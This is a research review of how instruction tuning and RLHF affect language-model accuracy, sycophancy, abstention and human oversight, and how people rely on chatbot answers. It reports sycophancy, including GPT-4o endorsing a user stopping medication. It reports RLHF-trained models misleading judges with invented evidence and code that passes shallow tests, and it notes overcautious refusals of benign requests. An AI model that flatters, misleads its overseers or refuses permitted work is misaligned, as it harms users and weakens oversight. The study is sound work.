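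*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) raises the objection that matters most for accuracy. The researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school-level math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the math version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version 0.24% of the time. People might have chosen differently, but a developer who looked only at GPT-4o's preferences would have kept the less accurate model.

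Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that the gains from training models to reason may be less superficial than the earlier results on chat suggested.

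Part of the dispute comes from the word "knowledge", which can mean anything a base model could be brought to produce or only what it produces readily. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\},$$

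the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help. The program must contain whatever it adds to the model, such as a prompt, tuning examples or changes to the parameters. If a few kilobytes are enough, the model already held nearly all the information the task needs.

Nobody can compute this minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs, which give upper limits on it. With 2025 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, they found programs of 151 kilobytes or less that gave strong results on some of their tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. Getting the best results from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, while the tuned versions reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. These results partly support both sides, since base models already contain most of what these tasks require, but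 post-training makes it much easier to access.

Tuning can also make a model worse at using information it already has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of text apart from word sequences or from the models' hidden states, but the models' answers did not distinguish them. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34 on average. Sensitivity is zero for a judge who can't distinguish the texts, and a drop of that size from zero would leave an unbiased judge right 43% of the time instead of 50%. On another task, judging whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

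To see what the data contributes, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to an otherwise identical tuning set. The resulting model did better on newspaper and textbook material, but its judgments of chat messages were reversed, and it tended to rate human messages as more like AI than the AI's own. The correct examples had taught it a rule that failed on another kind of text. Current commercial models also do poorly at this, so a chatbot's opinion on whether a student used AI is very weak evidence. In Laubrock's pilot test, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

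### Facts the base model lacks

Goldberg and Schulman had argued that demonstrations of unfamiliar facts teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in a tuning set of fixed size. They tuned a version of PaLM 2, a Google base model from 2023, on short answers about people, places and works.

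They first had to find out which facts the model had learned. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took the most likely token, and 16 more answers drawn at random. This gave them four categories:

| Category | Result in the test | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
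| Highly known | Most likely answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | The capital of Toledo District | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in random samples | Scott McGrew's occupation | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where Benedict is located | 36% |

During tuning, the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had picked up most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model memorized them. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relation as

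$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of tuning examples and each $N$ counts the examples of that kind the model has learned so far. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should get about 40.6% of new questions right. Once it has also learned the unknown half, it should get 36.4%.

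Tuning on a single category makes the damage clearer. These are the percentages of correct answers when training stopped at the best point and when it continued for 50 passes:

| Tuned only on | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, best point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known facts | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
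| Weakly known facts | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After memorizing only unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which recreates the experiment, treats this as forgetting. A greater willingness to guess wouldn't explain it, because the model's best guess on these questions used to be right. Goldberg's prediction of more false answers holds up in this setting. His explanation, that the model learns to assert things regardless of what it has learned, remains unproven because the test counted only right answers and gave no credit for abstaining.

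Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) report in *Stick to What You Know* that they reproduced the basic result on two newer small models, Qwen 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, both from 2025. They changed only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data, and they used ordinary instruction data instead of quiz questions. A language model split each demonstration into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge. They sampled two answers to each question from the base model. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two of the questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. For Qwen 3 4B, about a fifth of the claims failed this test. The dataset was widely used and written by humans, so demonstrations that go beyond the base model's knowledge are probably common.

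Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) that Llama 2 models tuned on long, detailed answers sometimes began with a correct reply and then added invented details, apparently to match the expected length. Some of these details came from tuning examples on similar subjects. A model tuned on simplified versions of the same answers gave shorter replies and invented details less often.

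Ghosh and colleagues also compared tuning all of a model's parameters with LoRA, a method that freezes them and trains a small number of additional ones. GPT-4 rated a LoRA model tuned on 1,000 examples as more factual than a fully tuned model trained on 326 times as many. However, Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B did better than all their tuned models, so the harm is not inevitable.

### Rewards for agreement and warmth

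If preference training gives users more of what raters like, it should produce flattery when raters like being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this link in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For example, the assistants would abandon a right answer when a user asked "are you sure?" or rate a text more highly when the user claimed to have written it.

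The researchers also analyzed the preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater had chosen. They then used Claude 2's reward model to score replies to users who stated a misconception. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but not in 45% of cases for the hardest misconceptions. Optimizing answers against such a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic. In 2023, by contrast, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced sycophancy on new prompts, without a loss on general benchmarks, by tuning models on artificial examples in which the right answer contradicted the user.

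On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that the model praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions, including one user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. On May 2, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", and that the primary signal had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that some testers had felt something was off before the release, and that it had no adequate test for sycophancy.

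OpenAI's account is valuable because outsiders rarely learn what went into a commercial reward. It is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, since the update combined several changes and OpenAI thought their combined effect might have caused the sycophancy. Developers have since begun to publish measurements of sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy when they test for it.

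A model may become less accurate even if nobody rewards agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues tuned each of five existing chat models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten in a warmer tone. On factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

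Training for a cold tone, used as a control, did not cause a similar loss, so the loss probably did not come from further tuning in itself. The warm models still did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change. The models in this experiment date from around 2024.

### Raters who miss mistakes

Raters could learn to notice flattery, but even when they try to reward correct answers, they can't always recognize them. Wen and colleagues studied this harder case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known solutions, answering questions about long passages (from the QuALITY dataset) and writing programs (from APPS). They trained models with standard RLHF, without intending to make them deceptive, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output from before and after this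 training.

After the training, human judges approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The judges' *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programs.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and a reader accepts 40% of the wrong answers. The reader comes away with 20 errors. If training raises the acceptance rate to 60% without changing the number of wrong answers, the reader comes away with 30 errors, even though the model appears better to the reader.

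The outputs suggest how this happened. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. On the programming task, some programs passed the judges' simple tests but failed on other inputs, and the code became harder to read. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because errors that raters miss do not lower the model's reward.

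Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and gave evaluators fairly short time limits. Larger models may make fewer errors on such tasks, and companies now use programs to check code during training, so a persuasive but broken solution is less likely to be rewarded. The experiment is more relevant to requests that no program can check, and to readers in a hurry.

### Training a model to abstain

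If unfamiliar facts in the demonstrations cause errors, a developer can remove them and train the model to decline instead. Becker and colleagues did this with a method called Recall Rewrite. A language model rewrites each demonstration to contain only claims the base model could recall. If too little remains to answer the question, the rewriting model may write a refusal. The tuning data then includes examples of both answering and declining, matched to what the base model has learned.

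The researchers then asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and had a language model check every claim against the person's page. The table shows the results for Qwen 3 4B. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Tuning | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
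| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% | about 4,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half the supported ones. The simpler method in the second row deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept nearly all the supported ones. Someone who can check answers might prefer a model tuned this way, while someone who can't might prefer the one that refuses.

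A single score can hide this choice. The study also reports FActScore, an average that counts every refusal as fully correct. Recall Rewrite raises it from 34.1 to 76.4, but about 50 of the 76.4 points come from refusals, and a model that refused every request would score 100. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the gain as better factual writing at the same coverage.

The model's usefulness depends on which questions it refuses. In the biography test, nearly all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary tuned model had made things up. On a second test, with 500 entities from fields such as finance and geography, the model refused 55 times after Recall Rewrite, compared with twice after ordinary tuning, and some of the 55 refusals were about well-known subjects. The share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by about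 a quarter.

Training models to refuse unsafe requests can have a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Raghavendra and colleagues left the published tuned version of Llama 3 8B out of an experiment on recent news because it did poorly. They attributed its poor performance to its strong training to refuse.

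The trade-off isn't fixed. The developer's own version of Qwen 3 4B, which had much longer post-training, refused about as often as the Recall Rewrite model but gave more than twice as many supported claims. It also gave about twice as many unsupported ones, because its biographies were longer. Even when a model refuses some requests, its remaining answers still need checking. The biographies that the Recall Rewrite model did write contained an average of about eight unsupported claims and ten supported ones.

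## A study of model errors and the people asked to spot them

Most research on tuning measures only the models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in September 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also tested whether people could tell right outputs from wrong ones. This group, based mainly in Valencia, is not the one that produced LIMA. The researchers warn that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard".

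### Models, questions and difficulty ratings

The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience. Six sizes of BLOOM and three of Llama 2 came in both base and tuned versions. BLOOMz, the tuned version of BLOOM, had only supervised training on many language tasks, which is instruction tuning in the narrow sense. Llama 2's chat versions also went through RLHF and safety training. The newer GPT models have no matching base versions in the study, so comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 mixes the effects of tuning with those of size and data.

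The questions came from five sets. Each rating in the last column is the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail.

| Set | Questions | Example | What the rating depends on | Rating of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | 24427 plus 7120 | Number of carries | 35 |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | Number of letters | 50 |
| Geography | 2,341 | The largest city less than 27 km from Toronto | How little known the city is | 92 |
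| Science | 1,544 | What a light shining through a diamond can do | People's own assessments | 37 |
| Transformations | 730 | Extract the domain from an email address | Length of the texts and edits between them | 39 |

The ratings come from the first of two human studies, in which the researchers compared how hard people expected questions to be with how well they answered them. For each set of questions, the researchers then chose the measurable property that best matched people's expectations. Counting carries, for instance, let them rate the difficulty of thousands of sums without asking people about each one.

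The models received every question in 15 wordings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. They always output the most likely next token. Programs sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. "Avoidant" covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that doesn't answer the question.

### Wrong answers in place of no answers

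With $i$ for the number of incorrect answers and $a$ for the number of avoidant ones, Zhou and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{i}{a+i},$$

the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers. They call it "ultracrepidarianism", from an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge.

Suppose a base model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. Wrong answers make up 20 of its 70 failures, a ratio of 29%. Its tuned version gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong, which raises the ratio to 45/50, or 90%. The tuned model gives 20 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones, so accuracy on the questions answered falls from 60% to 53%. But a model that gets 90 right, avoids 1 and gets 9 wrong also has a ratio of 90%, because the ratio doesn't measure how often a model fails.

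The real models followed the pattern of the first two. Tuned models were right more often, avoided answering far less often and gave many more wrong answers. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained with RLHF. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. Larger base models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, so tuning wasn't the only cause.

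### No safe level of difficulty

A model would be easy to supervise if it answered everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and failed or declined above it, because people could then use it only below that level. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to having such a cutoff, and found that tuned models came less close than base models.

Nearly all the models gave fewer correct answers as the human difficulty ratings rose, but mistakes remained even on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions of any set, once scores on the multiple-choice science set were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Refusal rates seldom rose with difficulty, so there was no level of difficulty at which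 a user could count on either a correct answer or a refusal.

The wording of a question also mattered. To measure this, the researchers took a question and a wording that had produced a correct answer, drew another wording at random, and calculated the probability $s^{c}$ that the answer would still be correct. They did the same for answers that were not correct, which gives $s^{\neg c}$, and averaged the two:

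$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^{c} + s^{\neg c}\right).$$

The measure $s$ is 1 if a model gets some questions right in every wording and the others wrong in every wording, and 0.5 if its successes are unrelated to the question. Tuned models were steadier than base models by this measure, but the difference varied with the difficulty of the questions. Some wordings gave better results than others on hard questions and worse results on easy ones. A user who settles on a wording because it worked on a hard problem may therefore get more errors on simple problems.

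### People judging the answers

In the second human study, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The error that matters most is accepting an incorrect output as correct. Zhou and colleagues looked for difficulty levels at which people made this error rarely enough to use a model safely.

They found such a region only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, and they attribute this to how simple those answers are to verify. A person can redo a short sum, or compare an anagram's letters with those of the proposed word. Someone who doesn't know the towns around Toronto can't check a city's name by reading it. Checking the answer to a science question may require already knowing it, and checking a transformation can mean comparing hundreds of characters.

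Participants could recognize hard questions, but they did not reject answers to them more often than answers to easy ones. The models made more mistakes on the hard questions, so people accepted answers where doubt would have helped most. Zhou and colleagues see this as overreliance.

### How far the warning reaches

Much of what the researchers counted as avoidance in base models wasn't caution, so the drop in avoidance after tuning doesn't represent an equal loss of caution. A base model that responds to a question with unrelated text, for example, has merely continued the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report that when tuned models avoided a question, their output more often stated that they couldn't answer. They call this a positive trend, though an inconsistent one and too small to make up for the overall drop. The drop is still a practical problem, because a neat wrong answer is harder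 for readers to notice than unrelated text.

Published replies to the paper seem to have been few and short. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper "very interesting and well-worked". He summarized it as showing that larger models do better on difficult tasks but become less reliable on simpler ones. The results support the weaker claim that errors on simple questions persisted while most of the improvement was on harder ones.

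"Simple" also depends on whom the researchers asked. They recruited mostly non-experts through Prolific, an online platform, and acknowledge that many of the questions were beyond the general population. Even the question about Toronto, a very well-known city, has a rating of 92. The geography set therefore probably contains few questions that people find easy, so it is poorly suited to finding a safe region among easy questions. A chemist would also catch errors in chemistry that these participants missed. But people often ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

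The second human study shows that people miss errors, but checking can still be useful. If a reader rejects 60 of 100 wrong answers, 40 get through instead of 100. It is dangerous, though, to treat that reader as a sufficient safeguard. In AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert goes further and says that user supervision "is not the solution". The anagram results count against such a general claim, because people supervised well when the answer was easy to check.

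Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers train models with data on what people find difficult and which errors people miss, and give models for medicine and other critical fields a way to decline to answer. Their co-author Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, describes work in progress on the second idea. Software estimates the model's confidence in each answer and substitutes "I don't know" when it falls below a threshold, such as 80%. She wants to judge thresholds by their effect at each level of difficulty, so that users get either a correct answer or an "I don't know" on straightforward questions. This can work only if the confidence estimates are accurate on those questions.

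The study's most important limitation today is its choice of models. None is newer than 2023, and the study excluded models that use tools or write long chains of reasoning. A chatbot that passes a 100-digit sum to a calculator will make different mistakes from one that predicts the digits itself.

### Examples from o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". A reader who counted letters would catch the mistake, because "mummy" has three m's and the puzzle has only two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one very hard geography question but got a much simpler one wrong, where the correct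 answer was Munich.

On some questions from the most difficult 1% of their sets, the o1 models spent more than 100 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The researchers call the examples anecdotal. The examples show that the faults still occurred, but not how often. The o1 and Claude examples in which a new wording turned a correct answer into a wrong one are especially hard to interpret, because the researchers used the public chat services, where the same wording can produce a different answer each time.

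Later work tested wording more systematically. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score based on ten subtly different versions of a prompt. On requests that limit the number of words, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, while the smaller Qwen3 32B scored 83% and 40%. Stronger models are steadier, then, but changing a detail of the prompt can still turn a correct result into a wrong one.

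### Declining to answer in newer models

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with the instruction-tuned models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models declined to answer a smaller share of the unanswerable questions, even in fields such as mathematics where they had received extra training and become more accurate. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but their final answer was still definite, so a reader who saw only the answer would miss the warning.

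*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in seven reasoning models and attributes it to their reasoning training. The models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, much as o1 had spent its 100 seconds. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that higher reasoning settings made the 2026 model GPT-5.4 less likely to decline impossible or ambiguous instructions for a robot. It suggests that more deliberation may lead a model to construct a plausible plan where no valid one exists.

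The questions in these tests have no answer, or lack information needed to give one, whereas the difficult anagrams in Zhou and colleagues' study have answers that the model fails to find. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is closer to that study because its 6,000 factual questions, in fields such as law, health and software, do have answers. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Each model gets an accuracy score and a "hallucination rate". For GPT-5 these are 39% and 81%. Because they add up to more than 100%, the second figure must be a share of the answers that weren't correct, as in Zhou and colleagues' ratio. The last two columns of this table follow approximately from the first two.

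| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | No answer, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5 answered most of the questions it couldn't get right, despite being invited to decline. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from the same year, declined most of the ones it couldn't get right, so avoidance doesn't inevitably disappear as developers tune newer models. Haiku gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but only about 42% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 44% for GPT-5. A Haiku user therefore sees fewer errors but has no better reason to trust any particular answer.

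Larger models aren't always more reliable. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that don't exist. The Qwen 3 models generally got better at declining to answer as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version made things up much more often, as did the largest Llama 3 model.

Developers can train a model to decline more often as questions get harder, which is the pattern Zhou and colleagues looked for. *REIN* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reflect on its draft answer and abstain when necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model answered "I don't know" to 3.2% of the easiest problems and 31.8% of the hardest. Such training can also reduce the number of correct answers, as *DeclineCraft* (2026) found with two models that left more than half of the answerable questions unattempted. A simpler step is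 to tell the model when it should not respond, which raised abstention in *AbstentionBench* for both ordinary and reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues used no such instructions, so their results may understate how often a well-configured product would decline.

### Whether difficulty still predicts errors

In 2024, the difficulty people had with a task was at least a rough guide to whether a model would fail at it. It still has some value for small models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on code deliberately made hard to read. For four small reasoning models, accuracy on a task correlated with human accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47, but for models with ordinary instruction tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

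The strongest models can now do well where people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human attempts were correct, and most models did better on the puzzles that people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people got wrong in all three attempts. Someone who trusted it only on puzzles that look easy would underrely on it, rejecting many correct answers.

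Models have also continued to fail on tasks people find easy. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known logic puzzles to make them trivial. Reasoning models that excelled at the originals tended to fail on the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorized the originals. They could solve problems with the same logic when the description was different. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily. Both studies predate the strongest current models, so their error rates may no longer apply, but the failures were of the kind Zhou and colleagues had described.

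*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives a reason to expect the mismatch to grow. As models learned to solve more problems that people find hard, human difficulty became a worse guide to what was hard for the models. This also complicates the idea that models should decline more often as tasks get harder for people, since a model that can reliably add 50-digit numbers has no reason to decline just because people find the task tedious.

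Asking a model how hard a question is doesn't reliably show where it will make mistakes. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated problems from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10 without solving them. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but their ratings barely matched their success on the rest. Adding a misleading detail lowered their success most on problems they had rated easy.

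The wording of an answer gives only a little more help. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that about three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss most of the errors. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, and answers without one 40%. The models also gave 471 answers to questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place the user meant. Only 27 of those answers first pointed out the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

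## Experiments on how people rely on and check answers

The participants who marked answers for Zhou and colleagues knew their task was to judge them. People using a chatbot are usually trying to do something else, such as choose a car or decide whether to see a doctor, and have to notice without prompting that an answer may be wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on what makes people notice, whether they then look anything up, and what they decide.

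### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews these experiments and distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as one. *Skepticism* means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. *Verification* means comparing the answer with another source, though a person can attempt this and still miss the error. *Reliance* means that the answer affects the person's decision. Someone may suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without looking anything up.

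A calculation with invented figures shows why the distinction matters. Suppose readers doubt half of the wrong answers they get, check half of those they doubt, and find the error in 80% of their checks. They catch

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 20\%$$

of the errors. If a warning raises the share they doubt from 50% to 70% and changes nothing else, they catch 28%. The warning has made people a good deal more skeptical, and most errors still get through. (The calculation leaves out people who reject an answer on suspicion alone.)

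All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, six also examine verification, and only two examine skepticism. So when a change to a chatbot lowers reliance on wrong answers, researchers often can't tell whether people doubted more, checked more or checked better.

### How sure readers are

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, did not see the model's own probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

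The researchers looked for two gaps between the model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In their illustration, a model gives its wrong answer a probability of 46%, but a reader of the fluent explanation puts it at 95%.

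People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the opening words matched the model's internal confidence, so readers can evidently use information about a model's uncertainty if the text contains it.

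The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions, even if they judged the chatbot's usual accuracy correctly. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, which depends on whether readers trust right answers more than wrong ones.

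### Explanations, sources and expressed doubt

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with answers they had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity and attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. The researchers mainly measured reliance, but they also recorded clicks on the links as a sign that participants were trying to check the answers.

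Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. The links were of the quality that real products supplied at the time, and some were flawed. Both features made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so a developer could not have told from users' confidence or satisfaction which feature was helping.

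Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Tuning probably adds to the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that people prefer detailed answers, so RLHF would be part of the reason chatbots explain themselves without being asked.

Three of the 12 explanations that accompanied wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. These contradictions arose naturally, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so something else about the three questions may have contributed to the lower reliance. A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer, but the other nine wrong answers came with consistent explanations.

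Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reached a different result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), where people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. The task may explain the difference, because a maze contains everything a person needs to check advice about it, whereas an explanation of a historical fact must itself be taken on trust. Zhou and colleagues' participants also did best on anagrams, where they could check an answer by comparing the letters.

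In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with a search engine built on a language model, which expressed uncertainty either in the first person or impersonally. According to Kim and colleagues, research of this kind has found that some expressions of uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately and others do not. They also mention that participants in the 2024 experiment rarely clicked on source links, which suggests that links help less when nothing prompts people to open them.

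*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that in the 2024 experiment, people with access to the AI looked things up less often and got fewer answers right than a group without it. Searching the web improved the AI group's accuracy, but not enough to match the group without AI. Participants reported their own use of other sources, so the figures on checking are less reliable than those on accuracy.

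### Warnings and descriptions of weak points

A general warning is the easiest measure for a company to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a permanent disclaimer with two alternatives: highlighting words with high model uncertainty, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. The 400 participants worked on logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but the methods generally failed to improve *appropriate* reliance, which requires accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

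Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 90% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. The user accepts 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If a disclaimer makes the user accept only 70%, still regardless of whether they are right, the user accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. That is six fewer errors but also 14 fewer correct answers, and 30% of the accepted answers are wrong in both cases. The disclaimer would still look effective in a study that counted only accepted errors.

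Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested the familiar notice in *"ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes" Warnings Fail* (2026), a randomized trial with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnosis. The notice made no significant difference to the students' reliance on ChatGPT, measured by how far they took its advice. This result doesn't rule out a small effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence on general warnings as weak and mixed.

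Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation that an AI had written. Participants came to trust AI less in general, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before. Believing that chatbots make mistakes may therefore do little to help readers who can't tell which statements are wrong.

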